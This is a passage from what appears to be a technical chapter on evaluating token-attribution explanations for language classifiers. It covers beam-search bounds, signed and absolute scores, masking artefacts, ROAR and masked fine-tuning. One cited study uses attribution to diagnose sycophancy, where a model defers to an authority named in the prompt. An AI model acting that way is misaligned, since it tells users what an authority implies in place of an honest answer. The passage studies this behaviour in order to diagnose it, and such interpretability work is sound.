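Even somebody who never shows a Beam ranking to a user can use the search to find out how high a score could go. Edin and colleagues run it twice for each text, once for the order with the highest comprehensiveness and once for the order with the lowest. They then place the score under test between these limits:

normalised value = (value − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

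They call the result normalised AOPC, after "area over the perturbation curve", another name for comprehensiveness. One printed version of the formula subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but their algorithm subtracts the lower one, as we do here. Sufficiency needs no further search, because keeping only the top tokens is the same as removing the others first. A ranking's sufficiency therefore equals the comprehensiveness of the reversed ranking, and its best possible value is the lower limit.

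In the invented model, the upper limit is 1.6 and the lower limit is −0.8, which comes from the order "slow, great, film, superb". The order that starts with "film" has a comprehensiveness of 1.2, which rescales to (1.2 + 0.8) / 2.4, or 83%. Random order scores 44%. Zero on this scale therefore means the worst possible order, rather than chance as in ACU and RACU.

The limits depend on how a model combines its inputs. Edin and colleagues compare two models with four inputs each. Both add 0.7 for the first pair of inputs and 0.3 for the second, but one adds the amount if either input in the pair is present, and the other only if both are. The highest possible comprehensiveness, with their divisor of T, is 0.6 for the first model and 0.925 for the second. Redundancy alone lowers the maximum, so a low raw score may reflect the model rather than the explanation. Normalising also fixes the problem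 in their example of two linear models, since the perfect ranking for each then scores 100%.

On a single text, normalising cannot change which of two methods scores better, because it shifts and scales both scores in the same way. It can change averages over many texts, but in the experiments it mostly affected comparisons between models. On AG-News, a dataset of news texts sorted by topic, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.90 for rankings of methods but only 0.25 for rankings of models. Someone choosing a score for one model can therefore usually skip normalising.

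The normalised values also show how much room for improvement remains. On long Yelp reviews, the best of eight methods reached 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suspect that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as that inputs act independently, fit the RoBERTa model less well, but they did not test this.

All of this relies on the search finding the limits. With B = 5, Edin and colleagues got nearly the same rankings as with an exhaustive search on texts of up to 12 words. On longer texts, they doubled the width until the limits stopped changing. A width of 5 was enough for four of the five datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000, even though its texts are shorter than the Yelp reviews. They speculate that the AG-News models respond only when several words are masked together, which is also why a narrow beam fails in the example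 with "film" and "plot".

At B = 5 on an A100 graphics card, the calculation for a BERT model took about one minute for a text of 100 words or word pieces and ten minutes for one of 512. Too narrow a search makes the upper limit too low, which inflates every method's score. For the invented model, a search with B = 1 would give an upper limit of 1.2, and the best order would score 120%. A score above 100% shows that the beam was too narrow, but the beam can also be too narrow when scores are below 100%.

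## Choosing between signed and absolute scores

Not every method offers a choice between a signed and an absolute score. Madsen and colleagues list the forms that exist for the five methods they compared, nine scores in all, counting both versions of the gradient norm.

| Method | Family | Signed form | Absolute form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Gradient | none | L1 norm, L2 norm |
| Input times gradient | Gradient | yes | yes |
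| Integrated gradients | Gradient | yes | yes |
| Leave-one-out (LOO) | Masking | yes | yes |
| Beam-search score (Beam) | Masking, by search | yes | none |

Dropping the minus signs usually turns a signed score into an absolute one. Madsen and colleagues say that most of the literature uses absolute scores, but that papers often don't mention this, so readers can only find it in the code.

### Why the gradient norm has no sign

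A norm adds up absolute values or squares, so it is never negative and cannot show whether a word counts for or against a class. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) give an example from a sentiment classifier in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. Every method they tried marked the word "questionable" as highly important, but only LIME and input times gradient showed that its contribution was negative. Zhou and Shah had to leave the gradient norm out of one experiment for the same reason, because it compared scores with people's ratings of how positive each word is.

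One could add a sign afterwards by copying it from the derivative for the word that is present. In the invented model, this would give "film" a score of 2.5 and "slow" a score of −2.5. But most of the 2.5 for "film" comes from the "slow" column, so the score would combine the sign for "film" with a size that mostly reflects "slow".

For the sign and size to match, the size must also come from the present word's derivative alone, as in input times gradient. Restoring the sign therefore replaces the gradient norm with a different score.

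### Sums and means over embedding dimensions

Programs that work with embeddings can also get a signed number by adding or averaging a token's d derivatives. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists the sum of the derivatives, their L2 norm, and their dot product with the embedding as common choices. Lopardo and colleagues include the mean.

The sum of a token's derivatives measures how fast f changes when every entry of the token's embedding increases by the same amount. This change does not correspond to swapping in any particular word, and its effect depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. For example, suppose a token has the embedding (1, 3) and the derivatives (2, −1). If we reverse the sign of the first dimension for every word in the vocabulary and make the model's next layer reverse it back, the model gives the same output for every text.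 But the token's embedding becomes (−1, 3) and its derivatives become (−2, −1), so the sum changes from 1 to −3.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the derivatives | 1 | −3 |
| L2 norm of the derivatives | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Dot product with the embedding | −1 | −1 |

According to the sum, the token has gone from supporting the class to opposing it, although the model behaves exactly as before.

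For RoBERTa, the sum is uninformative because the derivatives add up to zero for every token. RoBERTa subtracts the average over all dimensions after adding position information to each embedding, so an equal increase in every dimension has no effect.

Taking a mean causes no problem if the program first multiplies the derivatives by the embedding. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) averages the results of input times gradient. This average is the dot product divided by d, the number of embedding dimensions, so it has the same sign and gives the same ranking as the dot product. Readers of a paper that reports a "mean gradient" therefore need to know whether the multiplication came first.

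### Why Beam has no absolute form

Beam looks for the largest falls in the output and penalizes rises, so its ranking already separates tokens that support the output from tokens that oppose it. The ranks are all positive (4 for "great", 3 for "superb", 2 for "film" and 1 for "slow"), so taking absolute values doesn't change them.

The shift in the last step of Zhou and Shah's algorithm appears to avoid this problem. It subtracts the same number from every rank, chosen so that as many of the shifted ranks as possible have the same sign as their token's LOO score. When the search optimises comprehensiveness, the shift requires no extra forward passes, because the search begins by masking each token alone, which gives the LOO scores.

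In the example, subtracting 1.5 gives 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. "Film" is now positive and "slow" negative, as in LOO. Subtracting a whole number would leave one of them at zero. "Great" and "superb" have LOO scores of zero, so they don't help us place the boundary.

The ranks now have a zero point, but their absolute values still don't measure influence. "Film" and "slow" both get 0.5, although masking "slow" changes the output four times as much. The problem is worse in longer texts. If a review has 19 supporting words and one opposing word, the opposing word gets −0.5 after the shift, however strongly it lowers the output, so its absolute value equals that of the weakest supporting word. A token's distance from zero depends on how many tokens lie in between, and the shift cannot recover the sizes of the effects because ranking discards them.

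Searching for the largest change in either direction would be a separate method, which would sum the absolute difference between f(x) and the masked output at every step. In the invented model, beam widths of 1 to 3 would put "slow" first and reach a total of 7. A width of 4 would reach 8 with the order "great", "superb", "film", "slow", the same order that ordinary Beam finds. This search may therefore still mask the supporting words first, because opposite changes partly cancel. For example, masking "great", "superb" and "slow" together changes the output by only 1 point.

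### What taking absolute values removes

The signed integrated gradients in the example are 1.5, 1.5, −2 and 0.5. Someone who has only the absolute values, 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 0.5, faces sixteen possible combinations of signs. Completeness narrows these down, since the signed scores must add up to 1.5, but three combinations still fit:

- "slow" is negative
- "great" and "film" are negative
- "superb" and "film" are negative

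Once the signs are discarded, recovering them requires running the model again. It is therefore safer for software to store the signed scores and take absolute values only when a user asks for them.

*XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty, uses both signed and absolute scores. It ranks tokens by the L2 norm of each token's contributions across the embedding dimensions. It checks the calculation with the signed sum of all contributions, because the absolute scores do not satisfy completeness.

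Signs also matter when a user wants a score for a phrase or sentence. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes signed scores for language models that write out their reasoning, and adds them up to explain names, sentences and whole passages. In the invented model, the phrase "slow film" has a signed total of −1.5, so it counts against "positive". Its absolute scores add up to 2.5, which combines support for "positive" with opposition to it.

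With integrated gradients, the absolute value can also be taken earlier, at each point on the path before averaging. Suppose a token's derivative is 2 on the first half of the path and −2 on the second. The average is 0, and taking its absolute value still gives 0, but the average of the absolute values is 2. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), a study of image classifiers, compares two versions of its method that differ in this respect. One adds up the size of a feature's influence along the path, regardless of direction, to produce what the paper calls a sensitivity map. In the other, opposite influences cancel, so only features with a consistent direction keep a high score.

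A third option is to keep the positive scores and set the negative ones to zero. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) does this to study sycophancy, here the tendency of a model to defer to an authority mentioned in the prompt. It measures how much of the positive attribution falls on the text about the authority and how much on the question. About half of the 2.44 million tokens scored had negative integrated gradients, so absolute values would have counted a lot of opposing attribution as support.

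The same paper also reports a net version, which divides the net attribution of the authority part by the net attribution of both parts. This ratio becomes unstable when positive and negative scores cancel. For example, if the authority part has a net score of 1 and the question has −0.9, the ratio is 1 / 0.1, or 10, which makes no sense as a share. The paper's other argument against the net version is that it gave fewer statistically significant results. This argument is weaker, because a measure can produce more significant results without being more accurate.

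### The sign depends on the output and the comparison

The sign of a score depends on which output is being explained, so a signed heat map needs a label naming the class. In the invented model, the score for "negative review" is −f, so explaining that class gives "slow" a score of 2 and reverses all the other signs too. The absolute scores are the same for both classes.

Token scores change sign when they explain the loss instead of the top class's score. The loss falls as the probability of the correct label rises, so a token that supports the correct label gets a negative score. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* compares both kinds of explanation, but its printed formula for the loss omits the usual minus sign. Using the formula as printed would reverse the signs again.

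With three or more classes, a token's score can change sign depending on whether it is computed from a logit or a probability. Suppose a news classifier has logits of 0 for "sport", "business" and "science" when one token is masked, and logits of 2, 3 and 0 when it is present. The token raises the "sport" logit by 2 but lowers the probability of "sport" from about 0.33 to 0.26.

| Output explained | Token masked | Token present | LOO score |
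|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for "sport" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of "sport" | 0.33 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| "Sport" logit minus "business" logit | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "Sport" logit minus "science" logit | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The token is evidence for "sport", but stronger evidence for "business", so whether it supports "sport" depends on which class the user compares "sport" with.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) explains why a model predicted one word instead of another. One of its scores is the L1 norm of the gradient of the difference between the two words' outputs. This score can show that a token matters to the choice between the words, but not which word it supports, because swapping the words only reverses the signs of the derivatives and leaves the norm unchanged. The paper nevertheless describes the score as measuring how much a token raises the probability of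 the predicted word while lowering that of the alternative. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) instead scores each token by its contribution to the difference between the two logits, and the sign of that contribution shows which word the token supports.

The sign of a token's score also depends on what replaces the token. In a film review, "decent" may support a positive verdict compared with a placeholder but count against it compared with "brilliant". Liang and colleagues therefore describe their scores as support and opposition under a particular reference, in which an end-of-text marker replaces every token they want to explain.

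### How the masking test treats the two conventions

The table gives the results of all nine scores for the invented model. Scores are recomputed after every mask, and ties between "great" and "superb" go to "great". Beam search has a width of at least 2.

| Score | Masking order | f after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 masks | ACU | RACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed | great, superb, film, slow | 1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −2, 0 | 1.69 | 123% |
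| Beam | great, superb, film, slow | 1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −2, 0 | 1.69 | 123% |
| LOO, signed | film, great, superb, slow | 1.5, 1, 1, −2, 0 | 1.19 | 86% |
| Input times gradient, signed | film, great, superb, slow | 1.5, 1, 1, −2, 0 | 1.19 | 86% |
| Gradient norm, L1 | random, since all tokens tie | 1.5, 1.875, 1.75, 1.125, 0 (average) | 0 | 0% |
| Gradient norm, L2 | random, since all tokens tie | 1.5, 1.875, 1.75, 1.125, 0 (average) | 0 | 0% |
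| Integrated gradients, absolute | slow, great, superb, film | 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.69 | −50% |
| LOO, absolute | slow, film, great, superb | 1.5, 3.5, 3, 3, 0 | −1.19 | −86% |
| Input times gradient, absolute | slow, film, great, superb | 1.5, 3.5, 3, 3, 0 | −1.19 | −86% |

The absolute versions of integrated gradients, LOO and input times gradient all mask "slow" first, which raises f to 3.5. Absolute LOO ends up close to the worst of the 24 orders, which has a RACU of −95%. It accurately measures how far each word moves the output when masked alone, but it does badly here because the masking test counts a rise in f as an error.

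The gap is so large because the example has only four words and one of them counts strongly against the class. If no token had a negative score, the signed and absolute versions would rank the tokens identically. The rankings differ more as more tokens count against the class or as those tokens have more influence.

The sign must also be correct to be useful. On SST2, Madsen and colleagues measured a RACU of 171% for signed LOO and 55% for absolute LOO, but −12% for signed input times gradient and 24% for its absolute version.

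### Why RACU can exceed 100%

RACU's denominator represents a score that immediately lowers performance to its fully masked level. This is the best possible result for an absolute score meant to remove all the information the model uses. A signed score can lower performance below that level by removing only the supporting tokens and leaving the opposing ones in place. In the example, masking "great", "superb" and "film" lowers f to −2, while the fully masked text scores 0.

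The same thing happens when the test measures accuracy. On SST2, always choosing the more common class gives 51% accuracy, so a model given only masked words should score about 51%. If the model is given only the words that count against the correct answer, it may choose the wrong class nearly every time, and its accuracy can fall far below 51%. Madsen and colleagues describe this as tricking the model into predicting the opposite label.

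The highest RACU that any order can reach depends on how much opposing evidence the text contains. In the invented model, "slow" subtracts 2 points. The table shows what this maximum would be if "slow" subtracted less.

| Points subtracted by "slow" | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible RACU | 39% | 70% | 123% |

The best order is the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the model. If one text has a RACU of 123% and another has 70%, this is therefore no evidence that the first text's explanation is better.

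Madsen and colleagues warn that RACU for signed scores does not run from 0% to 100%, and report ACU alongside it. They still think RACU may help compare models of different sizes, because the unscaled areas depend on each model's performance. The example suggests caution in that comparison too, since two models may respond differently to the opposing words in a text. When the scores explain the same model on the same dataset, the denominator is the same for every score, so ACU and RACU rank the scores identically.

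### Whether the comparison is fair

Madsen and colleagues expect signed scores to do better because only signed scores can distinguish tokens that support a prediction from tokens that oppose it. They acknowledge that comparing them with absolute scores might therefore be unfair, and leave the decision to the reader.

One argument for comparing signed and absolute scores is that a user who wants to know which words led to a prediction has to choose one heat map. A heat map that also highlights words that count against the prediction is worse for this purpose. Keeping the sign requires no extra computation for input times gradient, integrated gradients or LOO, because the program already computes it before discarding it. On this view, the lower results of the absolute scores reflect a real disadvantage.

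The case against is that an absolute score makes no claim about direction, so a matching test would measure only the size of the change. Here are the results of such a test for the same masking orders, averaged over the first three masks:

| Score | Average size of the change in f |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed; Beam | 2.17 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 1.67 |
| LOO and input times gradient, absolute | 1.67 |
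| LOO and input times gradient, signed | 1.50 |
| Random order; gradient norm | 1.36 |

With the same scores and the same model, the absolute scores now beat random order, and absolute LOO overtakes signed LOO. Signed integrated gradients and Beam stay at the top because they mask "great" and "superb" while "slow" is still present, so the effects do not cancel. Testing by the size of the change is therefore not neutral either, but it shows that the negative results in the first table come from the choice of test.

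Another solution is to test the two claims separately. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for features inside a language model. It measures the rank correlation between the absolute scores and the sizes of the effects of changing a feature, and the correlation between the signed scores and the signed effects. Removing a supporting feature should lower the output, so the paper reverses the sign of the effect whenever the intervention removes a feature. The same measures would work for tokens, as long as the effects did not come from masking one token at a time, since LOO would then score best on both by construction.

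A study of signed scores may test them as absolute scores without making this clear. Sarpong and Commey describe the removal test as removing the features with the largest attribution magnitude, which ignores the sign. Zhou and Shah keep the sign, so they rank words that count against the prediction below words with no effect. In the invented model, integrated gradients gets −50% when tokens are sorted by magnitude and 123% when they are sorted by signed score. Readers can compare results from different papers only if they know how each paper sorted the tokens.

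Liang and colleagues use two conventions in the same study. They rank tokens by signed score for a deletion test that measures only how fast the output falls. For a second test, which also compares the remaining output with the remaining share of positive attribution, they set negative scores to zero. This suits the second test, but it gives opposing tokens the same score as irrelevant ones, so the ranking no longer determines which of them to mask last.

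Leaving out tokens with negative scores would be riskier. Zhou and Shah criticise an earlier study for doing this in a related test, which adds words back from least to most important and checks that the output keeps rising. A method could pass by subtracting a constant from all its scores until only the top word remained positive, as long as that word raised the output.

It is safest to compare signed scores with signed scores and absolute scores with absolute scores. In the example, integrated gradients beats LOO in both forms, scoring 123% against 86% when signed and −50% against −86% when absolute. These differences reflect how each method handles redundancy. Comparing signed integrated gradients with absolute LOO would mix that difference with the effect of the sign.

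### Matching the convention to the question

| What the user wants to know | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Which words led to this prediction? | Signed, highest values |
| Which words count against the prediction? | Signed, lowest values |
| Which words have a large effect in either direction? | Absolute |
| Where is the output most sensitive to small changes? | Gradient norm |

A lender that must give reasons for refusing a loan needs a signed score for the decision to refuse. An absolute score could rank a good payment record near the top because of its large effect, even though the record counted in the applicant's favour.

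An absolute score suits an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a word that reveals the applicant's sex, because the word is a concern whether it helps or harms the applicant. However, a score near zero would not prove that the model ignores the word. If two words reveal the same fact, each could mask the other's effect, as "great" and "superb" do with LOO.

The auditor may also want to average the word's scores over many applications. If the word raises the output in half of them and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the signed scores average to zero. Averaging the absolute values shows that the model uses the word. The auditor can then use the signed scores to see which applicants the word helped and which it harmed.

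## Keeping masked text familiar to the model

Performance on masked text can fall because the hidden words carried necessary information, or because the text is so unlike the training data (out-of-distribution) that the output is partly an artefact. Using the masking test means assuming that lost information is the only cause. The same is true of leave-one-out (LOO) and Beam, which compute their scores by masking.

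Ordinary training gives this assumption little support. RoBERTa and similar models learn to fill in masked words before fine-tuning, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, whereas a masking curve runs from 0% to 100%. Fine-tuning then normally uses no masks, and Madsen and colleagues think the model is likely to forget how to treat the placeholder. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa without masks and then masked the entire text, it did worse than always choosing the most common class. Missing information cannot explain that result, because a model can match that baseline without any input.

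### How a placeholder can distort the results

Suppose each placeholder in the invented model lowers f by 1 point, whatever word it hides. The table compares this version with the original, using the hand-picked order "film", "great", "superb", "slow".

| | Neutral placeholder | Placeholder subtracts 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| LOO for "great" and for "superb" | 0 | 1 |
| LOO for "slow" | −2 | −1 |
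| LOO for "film" | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Comprehensiveness, hand-picked order | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Comprehensiveness, random order | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| ACU, hand-picked order | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| RACU, hand-picked order | 86% | 35% |

Absolute LOO now ranks "film" above "slow", although "slow" affects f four times as much. Random order now gets a higher comprehensiveness than the best possible order did before. ACU does not change, because the random-order curve contains the same number of placeholders at every step, but RACU changes because its denominator depends on the fully masked output.

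Comparing a score's masking order with a random order cancels an artefact that depends only on the number of placeholders, but not one that depends on which words remain. Random masking leaves a mixture of words, while masking by a good score may remove every adjective and leave only words like "the" and "is". A model may respond differently to these two kinds of text.

### Why the artefact matters for a single model

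*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) made the problem prominent in work on images. Unless the model is trained further, it is hard to tell whether accuracy falls because information was removed or because the input is now unfamiliar to the model.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* finds this argument incomplete. For one fixed model, replacing the words clearly caused the fall. But Hase and colleagues object that people expect a heat map to reflect only what the model learned from its data. A model's response to an input unlike its training data also depends on its random starting weights and training settings.

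They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves just the placeholder, so every score is f(word) − f(placeholder), but training never taught the model what f(placeholder) should be. Suppose two versions of the model both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the placeholder 0.2 and the other 0.8. The score for "good" is then 0.75 in the first and 0.15 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

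Some ways of removing words disturb a model less than others. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST2, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five different ways. They removed the same tokens each time, so any difference in accuracy was due to the method. Accuracy was highest with the mask token and with an attention mask, which stops the rest of the model from reading the removed token. With BERT on SST2, accuracy was up to 10 points lower with zero embeddings than with the mask token. Averaging over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

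Accuracy measures familiarity only indirectly. Plausible replacement words can introduce evidence for the wrong class, so part of the accuracy loss they cause may come from misleading text rather than unfamiliar text. The comparison still supports using the mask token or an attention mask on a model that hasn't been prepared for masking.

### Retraining with ROAR

Hooker and colleagues proposed training new models on the altered data, a method they called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). For text, it works as follows:

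1. Train a model and score every token in the training and test texts.
2. Mask the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in each text.
3. Train a new model on the masked training texts.
4. Measure its performance on the masked test texts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20%, 30% and so on, using the original scores.

Repeating the procedure with random scores gives a curve for comparison. The placeholders are now familiar to the model, so a fall in performance means that the masked texts contain less usable information.

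Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on an artificial task with sixteen inputs, four of them informative. The worst possible order removes the twelve uninformative inputs first, which should not reduce performance. Under ROAR, performance did not fall until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

Redundant words can still make a faithful score look unfaithful, so Madsen, Meade and colleagues introduced Recursive ROAR, which adds re-scoring to step 5. Each newly trained model scores the remaining tokens, and these scores determine the next 10% to mask.

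They applied Recursive ROAR to eight datasets and two kinds of model, RoBERTa and an LSTM (an older design that reads a text one token after another) with attention. These are some of the RACU results:

| Dataset | LSTM, gradient norm | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient norm | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| IMDB | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
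| bAbI-2 | 66.3% | 34.6% | 57.8% | 42.0% |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

The faithfulness of a score depends on the model and the task. On SNLI, integrated gradients was less faithful than a random order for the LSTM but was the most faithful score for RoBERTa. With RoBERTa, it was more faithful than the gradient norm on SNLI and IMDB but less faithful on both bAbI tasks, though it takes about 50 times the computation. Attention weights, which earlier studies had called unfaithful, were among the best scores for the LSTM on most datasets. Madsen, Meade and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one score in general, and that users have to test the candidates on their own model and task.

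### What retraining costs and distorts

With ten masking levels and five random starting points, Recursive ROAR needs up to 50 training runs to test one score on one dataset. It also requires scoring the training texts. SNLI has 549,367 of these and 9,824 test texts, so this takes 56 times as much computation as scoring the test texts. Madsen, Meade and colleagues consider the method impractical for scores that take a lot of computation, such as SHAP, and difficult to apply to large language models. In image research, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five masking levels with three runs each, 120 training runs in total, and left out the large ImageNet dataset because it would have required too much computation.

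Retraining also lets the new model use label leakage, as in the earlier example of the word "and". On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when the share of masked tokens reached 60%, although fewer words remained in the texts. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that leakage can make a score look less faithful than it is, but never more. It can still distort comparisons between scores, because one may leak more than another.

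Retraining also changes the model under test. Suppose the deployed model is the second invented one, f = 1.5d, which uses only "film", although "great" would predict the label equally well. A faithful score ranks "film" first. But once ROAR masks "film", a new model can learn to rely on "great", so performance stays high and the faithful score appears to fail. Recursive ROAR would mask "great" next, but by then it would be explaining the retrained model instead of the deployed one. Madsen, Meade and colleagues accept that their method evaluates a type of model and not a particular copy.

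Retraining may also favour blurred heat maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards them in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. Blurring a map across neighbouring pixels has no exact counterpart for words, so it is unclear how much this bias affects tests on text.

### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues avoid repeated training by preparing one model for every masking level. They call the method masked fine-tuning. Training software processes texts in small groups called mini-batches, and the method alters every second text in each group:

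1. Draw a masking rate r at random, with every value between 0% and 100% equally likely.
2. Replace each token by the placeholder with probability r.
3. Train the model to predict the text's usual label.

The other half of the mini-batch stays unmasked, so the model still trains on the normal task. Developers usually check a model on a separate validation set after each pass through the training data and keep the best version. Madsen and colleagues use two copies of this set, one unmasked and one randomly masked, so the version they keep must do well on both.

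The uniform choice of r has a useful consequence. For a text of T tokens, the probability of masking exactly k of them is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> C(T, k) r<sup>k</sup> (1 − r)<sup>T−k</sup> dr = 1/(T + 1)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of T. Every number of masks from 0 to T is therefore equally likely, so training covers the whole masking curve evenly.

Training on masked text does not cover every combination of masks. For a 20-token sentence, the chance of masking one particular set of ten tokens is about 1 in 3.9 million, while the training run on SST2 produces at most about 270,000 masked texts. The model has to generalise from the combinations it was trained on to those that an importance score selects.

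Random masks do not depend on the label, so the model cannot learn anything about the label from the mask pattern during training. For a fully masked text, it can at best learn how common each class is. It should then perform at least as well on such texts as always choosing the most common class.

The table lists this minimum for all 16 datasets, next to the smaller RoBERTa model's performance on the full text. Depending on the dataset, the measure is accuracy, an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) or, for CoLA, a correlation.

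| Dataset | Task | Full text | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 75% | 47% |
| SNLI | Same | 91% | 34% |
| MNLI | Same | 87% | 35% |
| CB | Same | 65% | 22% |
| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 92% | 51% |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 86% | 41% |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 90% | 39% |
| SST2 | Sentiment of a sentence | 94% | 51% |
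| IMDB | Sentiment of a film review | 95% | 33% |
| Anemia | Diagnosis from hospital records | 84% | 39% |
| Diabetes | Same | 76% | 45% |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 59% | 0% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 80% | 62% |
| bAbI-1 | Artificial question answering | 100% | 15% |
| bAbI-2 | Same | 99% | 19% |
| bAbI-3 | Same | 90% | 18% |

Madsen and colleagues report that masked fine-tuning did not reduce performance on unmasked text for any dataset and improved it on some tasks, though they don't name the fine-tuning method behind the full-text figures they list. On fully masked text, performance fell to the expected minimum with masked fine-tuning but not with ordinary fine-tuning. Training only on masked texts also achieved this, but it lowered performance on unmasked text and often failed to converge.

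The minimum is a demanding check for only five of the datasets, because the other eleven consist of text pairs in which the second text always stays visible. On SNLI, models retrained on the visible sentence alone reach 71%, so a model could exceed the 34% minimum even if the placeholders badly disrupted its predictions.

Masked fine-tuning needs roughly twice as many passes through the training data as ordinary fine-tuning. On bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, up to three of five runs with the larger RoBERTa model failed to converge, though Madsen and colleagues suspect that better training settings would fix this. But one model trained this way can be used to test every score at every masking level. One such training run took 1 hour 19 minutes on SST2, while Recursive ROAR could need 90 runs to test nine scores at ten levels.

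### Earlier versions of the idea

Hase and colleagues proposed a similar method called Counterfactual Training in 2021. They add a copy of each text to the mini-batch and keep a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the copy's tokens. Accuracy on unmasked text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with tokens removed rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the ways of removing tokens almost disappeared.

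In the same year, in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Deng and colleagues independently developed a method for language models that predict the next token. Hase and colleagues describe it as equivalent to their own training with an attention mask. Both teams wanted explanations made of a few selected tokens. A full masking curve also includes levels that Counterfactual Training leaves out, such as 70% and 100% masked. The uniform masking rate used by Madsen and colleagues covers these levels.

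The 2021 experiments show how much familiarity can affect a comparison. Here are the comprehensiveness results on BoolQ from the section on search, next to those for models with Counterfactual Training:

| Method | Standard training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Anchors | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.8 | 12.2 |

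All the values fell, and LIME overtook random search, although their confidence intervals overlap. A clearer reversal occurred on SNLI for sufficiency, where lower is better. Anchors did better than LIME on standard models (11.9 vs. 20.0) but worse on models with Counterfactual Training (31.0 vs. 27.1).

Hase and colleagues explain the lower results by noting that strange inputs make it easier to find sets of words that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. A method may therefore score high on a standard model because it is good at finding strange inputs. But the two columns describe different models, and comprehensiveness can't be safely compared between models, so we can't attribute the whole difference to unfamiliar text.

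### Checking familiarity with MaSF

Good performance on randomly masked text does not guarantee that text masked by an importance score is also familiar. Madsen and colleagues check this with MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), a statistical test that they adapted from *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a work on images. MaSF compares activations, the numbers that the model computes internally, for different texts:

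1. Run the model on the validation texts, masked at random as in training. For each activation dimension in each layer, record the largest value among the text's tokens.
2. Do the same for a test text masked by an importance score, and find the share s of validation values that lie below the new value. The smaller of s and 1 − s is the p-value for that dimension, and a low p-value marks an unusual activation.
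3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method.
4. Compare each layer's result with the results for the validation texts, which gives one p-value per layer.
5. Combine the layers by Fisher's method and compare with the validation texts again, which gives one p-value for the text.
6. Combine the p-values of all test texts by Simes's method.

The combining steps are necessary because a model has thousands of activation dimensions, and some will look unusual by chance. Simes's method sorts N p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the one in position i by N/i, and keeps the smallest result. For example, 0.01, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.04, 0.4, 0.53 and 0.6, so the combined value is 0.04. Fisher's method computes −2 Σ log p, which becomes large when several layers are slightly unusual. MaSF compares this sum with the sums for the validation texts, so it does not have to assume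 that the layers are independent.

Madsen and colleagues ran MaSF for each importance score at each masking level. A final p-value below 5% is evidence that at least some of the masked texts are unfamiliar, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A value above 5% means only that there is no such evidence. The texts may still be unfamiliar in a way the largest activations do not reveal, or the validation set may be too small to show it. CB has only 50 validation texts, compared with 9,842 for SNLI. MaSF also does not use the model's output, so Madsen and colleagues read its results together with the performance figures.

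Only masked fine-tuning kept texts consistently free of warnings. The results were less clear on BoolQ, and Madsen and colleagues suggest that its training set of 7,542 texts was too small to make an ordinarily fine-tuned model completely forget the mask token.

MaSF flagged a few datasets, including bAbI-2, at 100% masking despite masked fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the check, because the validation data contain very few fully masked texts. The formula for the number of masks supports this explanation. A bAbI-2 text has about 100 tokens, so only about one masked text in a hundred is fully masked. With 2,000 validation texts, the check has only 10 to 20 fully masked examples to define what is normal.

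They also point to the model's good performance on fully masked text. This is weaker evidence, because a model can predict the most common class while still processing its input strangely. The anomaly cannot change how ACU or RACU ranks the scores, because every masking order produces the same text at 100% masking.

### What masked fine-tuning leaves open

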